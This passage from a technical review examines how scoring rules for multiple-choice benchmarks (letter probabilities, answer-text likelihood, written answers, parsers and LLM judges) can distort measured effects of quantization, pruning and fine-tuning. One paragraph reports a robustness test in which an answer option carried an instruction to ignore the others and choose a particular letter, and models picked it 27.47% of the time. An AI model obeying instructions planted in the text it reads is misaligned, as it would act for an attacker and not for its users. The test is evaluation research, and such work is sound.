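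Training, like quantization, can change these preferences. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama models on questions with either two or ten options, then tested them on ten-option MMLU-Pro questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to J. The models trained on two options chose A and B disproportionately often, while those trained on ten spread their answers almost evenly. The original models were in between.

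### Correcting for the preference

Averaging over option orders also works on a single item. In the invented photosynthesis question, the rescaled letter probabilities were 0.40 for A (carbon dioxide) and 0.60 for B (oxygen). Suppose that after the options are swapped, the model gives 0.25 to A (now oxygen) and 0.75 to B (now carbon dioxide). Carbon dioxide then averages 0.575 and oxygen 0.425, so the combined choice is carbon dioxide, even though the model preferred B both times. With four options, a full set of rotations requires four runs per question.

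PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes less computation. It estimates the model's bias toward each letter from reorderings of a small sample of items, then divides the letter probabilities on the remaining items by that estimate. If the estimate is 0.33 for A and 0.67 for B, the photosynthesis question in its original order gives 0.40/0.33 = 1.21 for carbon dioxide and 0.60/0.67 = 0.90 for oxygen, so the corrected choice is again carbon dioxide.

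Wei and colleagues, also in 2024, proposed asking each question in one order and in its reverse, and then choosing the option whose two probabilities have the largest product. Ok and colleagues call this the reversal product. They compared it with PriDe on benchmarks with at least three options:

| Correction | Accuracy range by letter of the correct option (points) | Pairs of models that change rank with the order | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation (points) |
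|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | 0 | 0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Reversal product | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal product | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe lowered the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged. It mainly changes which letter a model picks when it is uncertain, which narrows the accuracy range but doesn't make the ranking of models more stable. The reversal product removed about a third of the flips and lowered the skew, though by less than PriDe. Reversing four options pairs A with D and B with C, so a preference that declines steadily from A to D cancels out, but a preference for the two outer letters over the two inner ones remains.

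Neither correction adds much accuracy, and fewer flips don't mean more correct answers. Under the reversal product, the share of questions with a consistent wrong answer rose by more than twice as much as accuracy did. On about nine in ten of these newly consistent errors, the model chose the option it had already chosen most often. The correction therefore seems to reveal mistakes the model already tended to make.

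An evaluator who uses PriDe to compare a model before and after an intervention needs to estimate the letter preference separately for each version, just as with a judge's error rates.

### Reading the wrong token

Letter scoring also assumes that the model would write the letter next, as the same token the evaluator looks up. The evaluator looks up the letter alone if the prompt ends with a space, and a single token containing both the space and the letter if it doesn't.

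*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two forms on 15 models. On MMLU, the combined token raised every model's score by less than 2.5 points, which was enough to move first place from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B. On HellaSwag, it raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B by more than 11%. The paper recommends the combined token because it improves accuracy and usually makes the model's confidence more reliable. Tokenizing the whole text, including the answer, also normally produces this token.

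In the same MMLU results, this detail also changes the measured effect of fine-tuning. With the bare letter, Gemma 3 4B scores 56.25% and its instruction-tuned version 57.43%, an apparent gain of 1.18 points. With the combined token, the scores are 57.95% and 57.77%, an apparent loss of 0.18 points. The evidence of a gain therefore depends on the choice of token, though a loss of 0.18 points is too small to establish that the tuning did damage. The paper tests the effect of the space within each model, not the difference between the two versions.

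Much larger errors occur when the letter isn't the next token. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Some of these ways used a chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins.

| Prompt | What the evaluator scored | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template, no examples | written answer | 77.2% |
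| Chat template, five examples | written answer | 75.2% |
| Plain prompt, five examples | probabilities of the options | 75.8% |
| Chat template | letter probabilities at the first position | 21.1% |

The last score is below the 25% expected from guessing. Verma attributes it to scoring the first position when the template did not reliably make the answer letter come first. The other three results agree closely, which suggests that the model could answer the questions and that the evaluator scored the wrong position. The gap between scores from letter probabilities after a template and scores from written answers was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no single correction fits both models. An intervention that changes how a model opens its replies could widen or narrow this gap without changing which option the model eventually chooses.

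Evaluators may not notice such a failure, because rescaling the probabilities of the permitted answers to sum to one always produces plausible-looking numbers. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a multiple-choice question in a prompt and asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. The permitted forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted question ended with an instruction to answer with a letter, and many models began by answering that question. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, while the five permitted numbers together received about five trillionths.

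The forecasts were then no better than chance, which is 0.5 on the measure Guo and colleagues used: how often a question the reader answered correctly received a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong. The average for three Qwen3 models was 0.49. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the average to 0.62. On all nine models they tested with this prompt, the same opening raised the median total probability of the permitted answers from below one half to above it.

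There were other causes besides quoted instructions. The templates for Mistral and Falcon left out a final space, so these models often produced the space first. For Phi-3, all five numbers began with the same token, so the first token could not distinguish them.

Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling. A low total is a warning, but the score can still be informative. In a test of whether Qwen3 models could recognise their own correct MMLU answers, "True" and "False" together had a very low probability, but comparing their probabilities still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones 66% of the time.

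### Checking whether a gain comes from the letters

In *WOVEN*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether more even use of the letters could explain a training gain. They trained vision-language models to reason about how actions change a scene. During training, the models saw each question in all four option orders, and a later reinforcement-learning stage penalised uneven use of the letters.

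This could have raised the scores by itself. On a set of SPAR-Bench questions about camera movement, the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered A 64% of the time, although A was correct for only 29% of the questions. After supervised training on the full dataset, it chose each letter 23% to 27% of the time.

Fan and colleagues therefore scored the models again with circular scoring, which counts a question as right only if the model answers it correctly in every rotation. Random guessing on four options would earn 0.4%, and always choosing the same letter would earn nothing. For the model trained on the full dataset, the results were as follows:

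| Test | Standard scoring | Gain (points) | Circular scoring | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (spatial reasoning, two options) | 57.3% to 68.3% | +11.0 | 39.3% to 62.7% | +23.3 |
| ActionEQA (actions, four options) | 43.1% to 50.2% | +7.1 | 25.6% to 35.4% | +9.8 |
| SPAR-Bench (camera movement, four options) | 26.4% to 41.8% | +15.3 | 0.4% to 20.3% | +19.9 |

The gain was larger under circular scoring in all 12 comparisons, which covered four trained models on these three tests. But circular scoring is stricter as well as balanced, so it also rewards consistency. The SAT results make this visible, because the standard score on that test already averages over both orders of the options. The percentages imply these counts for its 150 questions:

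| | Right in both orders | Right in one order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59 | 54 | 37 |
| After training | 94 | 17 | 39 |

Circular scoring shows a gain of 23.3 points because the model now answers 35 more questions correctly in both orders. Standard scoring shows a gain of only 11 points because it had already given half credit for questions answered correctly in one order. Both scores balance the positions on this test, and a more even use of letters can't by itself explain either gain.

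In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues kept the same questions, images and letter balance but scrambled which action led to which outcome. Models trained on the scrambled data averaged 27.5% on the SPAR-Bench questions under standard scoring, compared with 26.4% before training and 54.9% after training on the correct data.

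## The case for scoring the answer's text

A model that is small, early in its training or damaged by compression may find the right answer but fail to match it to its letter, and then its letter score looks like guessing. The strongest argument for scoring the answer's text with a bare prompt is that it avoids this problem by using no letters.

### Models that can't yet use the letters

*OLMES* gives an example from the training of OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Early in training, its letter score on MMLU was at chance, while its answer-text score already showed some knowledge. After about 400 billion tokens, the letter score began to climb and then overtook the answer-text score, which levelled off. Someone who looked only at the letter score would have inferred a sudden gain in knowledge, although much of the rise probably came from learning the format.

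The same work compared 15 base models (trained only to predict text) with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, the eight weakest were near chance when scored by letter but above chance when scored by answer text. Text scoring worked poorly for strong models. Llama 3 70B got 93.7% with letter scoring and 69.0% with text scoring, partly because text scoring can't properly handle options such as "none of the above". Text scoring can also hide differences between models. On a public leaderboard that used it, Llama 2 13B got 59.4% and Llama 3 8B got 60.2%, while Meta's own letter scores for the two were 67.6% and 78.6%.

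*OLMES* therefore sets no model-size limit for either rule. It tells evaluators to run both on every model and report the higher score, using fixed prompts and five hand-picked solved examples per benchmark. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes a later generation of OLMo models, follows this procedure.

Taking the higher score makes sense for comparing models of very different strength, but it is risky for measuring an intervention. Suppose an intervention lowers the letter score from 50% to 40% and raises the text score from 42% to 45%. The reported score falls from 50%, a letter score, to 45%, a text score. The change in the higher score always lies between the changes under the two rules, so it can't show a gain when both rules show a loss. But when one rule shows a gain and the other a loss, the reported change hides the disagreement. *OLMES* was not designed for this use. It leaves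 the evaluation of tuned models to future work, and it advises against loading a model in 8 bits unless the results are identical.

### Benchmarks that suit one rule

The better rule also depends on the benchmark. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without solved examples. They computed text scores with a bare prompt and averaged them over the answer's tokens.

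| Benchmark | Letter | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% |

The last three benchmarks ask the model to complete a passage, which is close to what it did in training. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why text scoring suits these benchmarks. Many questions in the other five make sense only if the model can see the options.

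On HellaSwag, letter scoring could hide most of the damage an intervention does. The model's letter score is only about nine points above the 25% expected from guessing, so an intervention that destroyed its ability to pick a plausible ending could lower that score by little more than nine points. The same intervention could lower the text score by about 46 points.

Solved examples in the prompt reduce the mismatch, although Lee and colleagues found that even ten examples often didn't remove it. This reduction may explain why *OLMES*, which uses five examples, found that strong models' letter scores caught up with their text scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

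Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier to choose the rule separately for each question, and accuracy rose. But the classifier's input included the position of the correct answer, so it could have learned to pick whichever rule was likely to give the right result. The higher accuracy is therefore hard to interpret as a better measurement.

### A model that always answered A

Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, tested an extreme form of quantization that restricted the weights in the linear layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B to three values. They then trained the model on 72.4 million tokens to recover some of the lost performance. The ternary model scored 22.97% on MMLU when scored by answer letter. It answered "A" on 13,852 of 14,042 questions, so the score mostly reflected how often A was correct.

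Malik and colleagues switched to scoring the text of each answer, with scores normalised for length. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct option from the model's internal state.

| MMLU measure | Original model | Ternary model | Measured effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 44.72% | 22.97% | −21.75 |
| Answer text | 27.0% | 27.3% | +0.3 |
| Linear probe | 43.76% | 26.68% | −17.08 |

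The effect changes sign, but the text result is not evidence that the knowledge survived. The original model was already close to chance under text scoring, so losing knowledge could hardly lower its score. The percentages also appear to come from a sample of 300 questions, so 0.3 points is one question. An evaluator who used only text scoring might have concluded that the compression was harmless.

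The probe results suggest that letter scoring correctly indicated a loss of knowledge, even though the model's answers were useless. Malik and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was mostly gone, not just hidden by a faulty output. This is plausible but not certain, because the probe has four output classes, presumably the four letters, and could also miss knowledge that the model still had but no longer connected to a letter.

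Text scoring was more useful on easier tasks. On ten benchmarks where the ternary model could still tell the options apart, it kept 77.1% of the original's accuracy on average, but this figure includes the points available from guessing. On PIQA, the ternary model scored 60.7% and the original 69.0%, a retention of 88%. Guessing between PIQA's two options gives 50%, so the ternary model kept only 10.7 of the original's 19 points above chance, or 56%.

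A model can also choose the same answer every time under text scoring. The ternary model did this on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and scored the same 62.7% as the original. To catch such cases, Malik and colleagues counted a task as a real ability only if the model passed two tests, each by at least two standard errors. Its accuracy had to exceed both chance and the score from always giving the most common answer, and its balanced accuracy, which weights each possible correct answer equally, had to exceed chance.

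### Separating the display from the scored string

Luo and colleagues used their three procedures to test 18 open-weight models on 2,399 questions from four benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The procedures separate the effect of displaying letters from the effect of scoring them.

They wanted to know how strongly a model's success on a question depends on which option is correct. For each procedure, they fitted a statistical model that places questions close together if the same language models do unusually well on them. They then measured how often neighbouring questions had the correct answer at the same letter or position. On their scale, called alignment, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

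| Change in procedure | Change in alignment, 17 models (95% interval) | Change in alignment, 18 models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Add letters to the list, still score the text | −0.019 (−0.042 to 0.001) | −0.023 (−0.045 to −0.004) |
| Keep the lettered list, score the letter instead of the text | +0.063 (0.037 to 0.095) | +0.091 (0.053 to 0.134) |

Alignment rose when the evaluator scored the letters, but not when the letters only appeared in the prompt. Including the eighteenth and smallest model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, made the increase almost 50% larger. This fits the idea that weak models have particular trouble with letters, though one model is limited evidence.

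These results favour a compromise in which the evaluator lists the options and scores their text. The model can compare the options, as Borchmann's examples require, and its score depends less on the correct answer's position in the list. Some of the difference could come from answer length, though, because the text scores were sums over each answer's tokens.

When Luo and colleagues reassigned the letters but left the options in place, the models chose the same option in 57% of cases and the same letter in 19%. The extra alignment therefore isn't simply the result of models favouring a particular letter. Because the options didn't move, though, some of the 57% could come from a preference for a position.

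The choice of rule also had little effect on the models' ranking. The rankings from letter scoring and from text scoring without letters had a correlation of 0.98. When Luo and colleagues statistically removed the estimated effect of the letters, the correlation fell to 0.88, so this adjustment was no substitute for scoring the text. However, a stable ranking of 17 models is weak evidence about a change of one or two points within a single model.

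### Wording, popularity and length

The main weakness of text scoring is that an answer's probability depends on more than whether it is correct. One reason is surface-form competition, as between "carbon dioxide" and "CO2" in the photosynthesis question. In an example from Holtzman and colleagues, a person wants to submerge himself in water and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a sensible answer that isn't listed. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* points out that a question can make the right idea more likely without determining how the model will word it.

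One way to avoid the problem is to score the same string for every option. On COPA, a test of causes and effects, Holtzman and colleagues put each possible answer in the prompt and scored the probability of the original statement after it. All the scoring methods did well this way. WinoGrande works similarly, since both options have the same scored continuation and differ only in the text before it. Most benchmarks can't easily be rearranged like this.

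The alternative is to correct the score, but no correction works best in every case. Holtzman and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3 without giving it solved examples. The table also includes a control that omits the question and picks the option with the highest probability after a neutral prompt.

| Benchmark | Chance | Question left out | Summed | Mean | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
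| ARC Easy | 25% | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |

The control helps explain the differences. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, generally popular options tend to be wrong, so correcting for popularity with PMI raises accuracy. On HellaSwag and ARC Easy, popular options are right more often than chance, so PMI discards a useful clue. COPA doesn't fit this pattern, because the control scored 56.0%, slightly above chance (50%), but PMI still raised accuracy from 85.2% to 89.2%.

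*OLMES* deals with this by fixing a correction for each benchmark, mainly the one that gave its 15 models the highest scores. It prescribes PMI for ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, and division by characters for ARC Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA, SIQA and MMLU. BoolQ and WinoGrande need no correction, though dividing by characters can raise BoolQ scores slightly because "yes" is one character longer than "no". Fixing the correction in advance stops evaluators from choosing whichever one best supports their result, but the correction that gives unmodified models the highest scores doesn't necessarily measure a change most accurately.

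Differences in answer length alone can reverse the measured effect of an intervention. In the following invented example, each of two items has one short and one long answer, and the intervention makes the long answer more probable in both.

| | Tokens | Summed, before | Summed, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A, correct answer | 4 | −4.0 | −2.8 | −1.00 | −0.70 |
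| Item A, wrong answer | 2 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Item B, correct answer | 2 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Item B, wrong answer | 4 | −7.0 | −5.0 | −1.75 | −1.25 |
| Accuracy | | 1/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 |

Before the intervention, summed scoring gets item A wrong because the correct answer is long. The intervention raises that answer's score enough to make it the highest. It also raises the score of the long wrong answer to item B, but not above that of the correct answer, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. Mean scoring penalizes long answers less and gets both items right before the intervention. The added probability then gives the long wrong answer to item B the highest score, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

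Both rules use the same prompts, model and probabilities. Fine-tuning on long replies could plausibly shift probability in this way, as could quantization if it affected the later tokens of an answer differently from the first. An evaluator who reports only "answer-text accuracy" doesn't say which rule was used, and the rule determines whether the intervention appears to help or hurt.

### Subtracting the pull of the options

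Cho and colleagues measured how often the options themselves determine the result. For each question, they split the gap between the two highest-scoring options into the part that remains when the question is removed and the part that the question adds. They call the choice "choice sensitive" if the first part is larger. The photosynthesis example is choice sensitive. The question favours "carbon dioxide", and summed scoring selects "oxygen" only because it is the more common answer after a neutral prompt.

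With a bare prompt, about 50% to 60% of choices were driven mainly by the answer options rather than the question, compared with 20% to 40% when the prompt listed the options. Dividing scores by answer length didn't help. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered MMLU questions with a bare prompt and summed scoring, 52% of its choices were driven mainly by the options. Fewer than a third of those were correct, compared with 59% of the choices driven by the question.

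Their remedy is the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, or NPSQ. With x for the prompt and u for the same prompt without the question, it is

NPSQ(a) = (log P(a | x) − log P(a | u)) / (−log P(a | u))

The numerator is the PMI score. The denominator is the largest value the numerator could reach, since a log-probability can't rise above zero. NPSQ therefore measures how much the question raises the answer's log-probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. For the photosynthesis question, it is 0.781 for "carbon dioxide" and 0.777 for "oxygen", so the correct answer scores higher by a much smaller margin than under PMI.

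Cho and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by replacing one wrong option with an irrelevant one. On HellaSwag, the model chose "Hello, everyone." 93.19% of the time under summed scoring, and accuracy fell by 54 points. Under mean scoring, it chose a longer greeting 41.30% of the time on ARC Challenge. Under NPSQ, it chose either greeting less than 0.17% of the time.

Letter scoring had a similar weakness. An option containing an instruction to ignore the others and choose a particular letter was chosen 27.47% of the time on MMLU, and NPSQ reduced this only to 10.13%. On ordinary questions, NPSQ was more accurate than the usual scores with a bare prompt but slightly less accurate when the prompt listed the options.

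The greeting test is less impressive than it looks, because a greeting is probable with or without the question, and NPSQ subtracts the probability an answer has without it. The method also makes interventions harder to measure, since they can change the probabilities after the neutral prompt. Suppose the correct answer has a log-probability of −2.0 after the question and −8.0 after the neutral prompt, and the wrong answer has −2.1 and −7.0. Their NPSQ scores are 0.75 and 0.70, so the item is scored as correct. If the intervention only raises the correct answer's log-probability after the neutral prompt to −6.0, its NPSQ score falls to 0.67 and the item is scored as wrong, although the model responds to the question as before. PMI would make the same switch.

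### Giving every option the same label

Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, replace the letters with identical dashes and ask the language model to write out the whole answer. A small embedding model, which represents the meaning of sentences as vectors, then finds the option closest to the reply. This is strictly generated-answer scoring, but it addresses several complaints about text likelihood. The language model sees all the options and can reason before it answers, no length correction is necessary, and a paraphrase can still count.

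Nowak and colleagues built NonsenseQA to expose the shortcuts that letters allow. Its questions and answers consist of random words, so a model should score 25%. But when they put the correct answer in the same place in the test question and in all five solved examples, some models scored above 95% with letters. When dashes replaced the letters and models had to give the full answer, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25%. Requiring the full answer helped more than removing the letters, which agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that the scored string matters more than the display.

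On five real benchmarks, they moved the correct answer through every position and measured how much accuracy varied. The table gives the variance under their method divided by the variance under letter answers, as a geometric mean over the 13 models.

| Benchmark | Variance ratio |
|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.11 |
| INCLUDE (exam questions in four languages) | 0.23 |
| ARC | 0.33 |
| GPQA | 0.49 |
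| MMLU-Pro | 0.99 |
| All five | 0.33 |

The method cut the variance to a third overall, with a small loss of accuracy and about 3% more computing time in one test. It made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, though the variance for GPT-OSS-20B nearly quadrupled there. Giving every option the same label removes a preference for particular letters, but the options still appear in an order, so a model can still favor certain positions.

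The method also depends on the model following instructions. For most models, more than 95% of the MMLU-Pro replies contained the requested phrase "the answer is", but for two DeepSeek models the shares were 73% and 84%. When the phrase was missing, the program used looser patterns, and in 17% of the replies from one of these models it took the last sentence. An intervention could change these shares and therefore the score.

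## The case for scoring what the model writes

The strongest argument for generated-answer scoring is that it tests the output people receive. People rarely give a language model a list of options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) cites a study of shared chatbot conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple-choice questions. Letter and answer-text scoring check only whether the model ranks the correct option above the other listed options. When the model writes a reply, it can also produce text that matches none of them, so an intervention can ruin the reply without changing how the model ranks the options.

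Generated-answer scoring also lets the model reason before it answers, which letter scoring does not.

### When the letter and the reply disagree

In *"My Answer is C"* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues documented a mismatch between first-token probabilities and text answers in instruction-tuned models. The same mismatch probably caused Verma's low letter score with a chat template, since a reply need not begin with the letter.

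Molfese and colleagues later measured how well several methods recover the answer a person would read in a model's reply. They gave questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, to eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four people read a sample of 1,000 replies and recorded which option each reply gave, or that it gave no valid answer. The table shows each method's agreement with these readings as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance and is scaled here so that complete agreement is 100.

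| Method | Free reply | Reasoning requested | Fixed answer format | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| 18 text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Llama (8 billion parameters) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder-Qwen (0.5 billion parameters) | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| People with one another | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

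The xFinder models are language models that their developers fine-tuned to extract answers from replies.

Letter probabilities matched the replies much better when the prompt required a format such as "Answer: C", so the mismatch depends heavily on the prompt. For this reason, Raman and colleagues tell models to write only a single letter. But an intervention that weakens a model's ability to follow instructions could bring the mismatch back.

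A fixed format makes replies easiest to read, but it may also make the model's answers less accurate. With xFinder as the extractor, the eight models scored 1.7 points lower on average when they had to use a fixed format than when they could reply freely. The gap was 2.5 points on science and mathematics questions.

### Pruning and the written answer

The most direct evidence that the choice of scoring rule matters for an intervention comes from pruning. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked whether a pruned model that answers wrongly has lost the answer or can still pick it out of a list. In their main test, they removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B using WANDA, which scores each weight by its size and the activations it acts on, then removes the lowest-scoring weights without retraining.

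The questions came from TyDiQA, which asks about a supplied passage in several languages. Wen and colleagues used 200 questions in each of nine languages, because one round of pruning damages languages very unequally. Accuracy in open generation fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. They scored the same questions in three formats:

| Format | How the evaluator obtains an answer | Mean normalised drop after pruning |
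|---|---|---|
| Open generation | The model writes an answer without seeing any candidates | 0.21 |
| Candidate-shown generation | The model writes an answer after seeing the correct one and three wrong ones | 0.10 |
| Multiple-choice scoring | The evaluator takes the candidate with the highest log-likelihood | 0.05 |

The normalised drop is the accuracy lost in a format relative to the most that could be lost in that format. This adjustment is necessary because the unpruned model scored 46.9% in open generation but 90.0% in multiple-choice scoring.

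Wen and colleagues found that pruning lowered accuracy on average in all three formats, so the format changed the size of the measured effect but not its sign. An evaluator who used only multiple-choice scoring would have seen the damage but badly underestimated it. About two thirds of the difference in measured damage between the first and third formats disappeared in the second, where the model wrote its answer but could see the candidates. An evaluator who asks for written answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions would therefore also miss much of the hidden damage.

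They examined the questions that the original model got right in both open generation and multiple-choice scoring. For about 28% of these, the pruned model could no longer write the answer but still selected it from the candidates. The share was 12% in English and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 among all possible next tokens, compared with 17 on questions the original model had already failed.

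Sampling supported the same conclusion. With greedy decoding, pruning reduced accuracy on 100 questions per language from 46.9% to 37.8%. But the share of questions for which at least one of ten sampled replies contained the correct answer barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning often lowers an answer's rank without removing it from the model.

The 28% figure covers only questions the original model got right, so it can record losses but not gains. In English, the model could no longer answer 12% of those questions in writing after the intervention, yet overall accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Some other English questions almost certainly went from wrong to right.

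Scoring written answers is also imperfect. The program counted a reply as correct if it contained the expected answer after minor clean-up. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the pruned model wrote "the 15th century", but the expected answer was "Around 1427". Wen and colleagues treat this as an error, but 1427 is in the 15th century, so the reply is vague rather than false. Part of the measured damage may be a change in how precisely the model answers. A single solved example in the prompt cut the loss from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic, which fits both this explanation and that of Wen and colleagues.

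The pattern held for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, and on a second dataset. But among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8B and 14B versions clearly lost more in open generation. The smaller ones lost at least as much under multiple-choice scoring. The format that shows the larger loss therefore differs between models, but this is not a reversal in the sign of pruning's effect. These results are all for heavy pruning, and lighter compression may have different effects.

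### Parsers that respond to the intervention

Parser errors that change with an intervention also occur in practice. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe several in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, from their own work fine-tuning open-weight models to reason in Greek. Their prompt asked for a final line with "The answer is" followed by a letter, but their parser scanned the whole reply and took the last option mentioned.

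If a model writes "The answer is B" and then explains why C is wrong, this parser records C. It therefore penalises models that discuss the other options after answering. On one test it produced a gain of 29.8 points for the fine-tuned model, but the gain disappeared when the parser looked for the requested line first.

That repair has its own problem, because a fine-tuned model may stop writing the requested line. On Greek versions of HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the original Qwen model omitted the line in 0.5% of its replies and the fine-tuned version in 22.9%. When the line was missing, the parser searched the rest of the text. Accuracy fell from 82.4% before fine-tuning to 75.8% after, a loss of 6.6 points. Among replies that contained the line, the loss was 4.0 points, so some of the measured loss was probably a failure to follow the format. The smaller figure isn't a reliable estimate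 either, because the two versions may have omitted the line on different questions, and those may have been the harder ones.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also report a sign reversal between two ways of asking for a written answer. All twelve of their fine-tuned models appeared to have lost commonsense ability, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When they asked the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. They withdrew the claim that fine-tuning had caused a loss.

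On 300 questions, however, these effects amount to about nine and five answers. The twelve models' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks if they share one original model as their baseline, because an unusually good baseline score would make all twelve look worse. The reversal is a good reason to distrust the claimed loss but not strong evidence of a gain. The letter-only prompt isn't always better, either. On logic questions with three possible answers, it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

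An even larger error came from a parser that mishandled citation markers the prompt had requested. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran a synthetic test in which a small model answered questions from supplied text, with or without a wrong hint in the conversation. The prompt asked the model to cite its source with a short marker in brackets. The parser kept the marker as part of the answer, so the answer didn't match the key.

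Without the hint, the parser marked 154 of 400 replies as correct. With the hint, it marked none of 400 as correct, an apparent drop of 38.5 points. After Pagadala and colleagues deleted the citation marker and reran the parser, all 800 replies were correct. The hint had changed only how often the model added the marker. In the misclassification formula, the true share of correct answers was 1 in both conditions, and sensitivity fell from 0.385 to 0. This intervention changed the prompt of a model answering open questions, but fine-tuning a model to cite its sources could cause the same error.

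### Length limits and missing replies

Evaluators normally cap the number of tokens a model may write, and an intervention can change how soon the model reaches that cap. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that Greek takes 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the models they tested. A model that switches to reasoning in Greek therefore writes fewer words before reaching the same cap.

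Whether this hurts the score depends on how much the model writes. Fine-tuning shortened the Qwen model's reasoning, cutting its median use from 1,788 tokens to 586. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the median rose from 396 to 640. A tight cap could therefore make the same training look helpful for Qwen and harmful for GPT-OSS-20B.

Missing answers also affected *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026), which tested nine models on Chinese translations of MMLU questions. Eight gave a readable letter at least 97.8% of the time, but GPT-5.4-mini did so only 82.5% of the time. Its failed replies were empty, which suggests that it used up its tokens on reasoning.

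Lin and colleagues left unreadable replies out of the accuracy estimates. This is reasonable if the failures are unrelated to difficulty, but a model is likely to reason longest on hard questions. If an intervention lengthens its reasoning, more of its replies to those questions can run out of tokens before they give an answer. Leaving these replies out removes hard questions from the score after the intervention and can produce an apparent gain. Counting them as wrong can make the model appear to have lost knowledge when it only ran out of tokens.

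In another experiment, they rewrote the Chinese questions in more natural language. The rewriting appeared to affect English-centred and Chinese-optimised models differently, but the new prompt mistakenly printed each option's letter twice. After they removed the duplicate letters, GLM-4.5 gave a readable answer only 34% of the time. Without that model, the difference in the rewriting's effect between the two groups was −0.1 points, with an interval from −5.3 to +5.8.

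### Judges that answer the question themselves

Using a language model as the judge avoids some of these errors. In the comparison with human readers, both xFinder models did better than fixed text patterns on free replies. But when the evaluated models reasoned before answering, the xFinder models' agreement with people fell to about 90, while agreement among people was still 97.

Molfese and colleagues traced many of the disagreements to replies that contradict themselves. One model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, then finished with "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers recorded no valid answer, whereas xFinder accepted an option. An evaluator could defend accepting the final letter, so even the human labels depend on a rule for handling contradictions. The judge needs to apply that rule consistently when measuring an intervention's effect.

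Molfese and colleagues wrote 1,000 replies whose conclusions contradicted their reasoning and another 1,000 that argued for several answers. The larger xFinder model rejected only 1.9% of the first set and 10.9% of the second.

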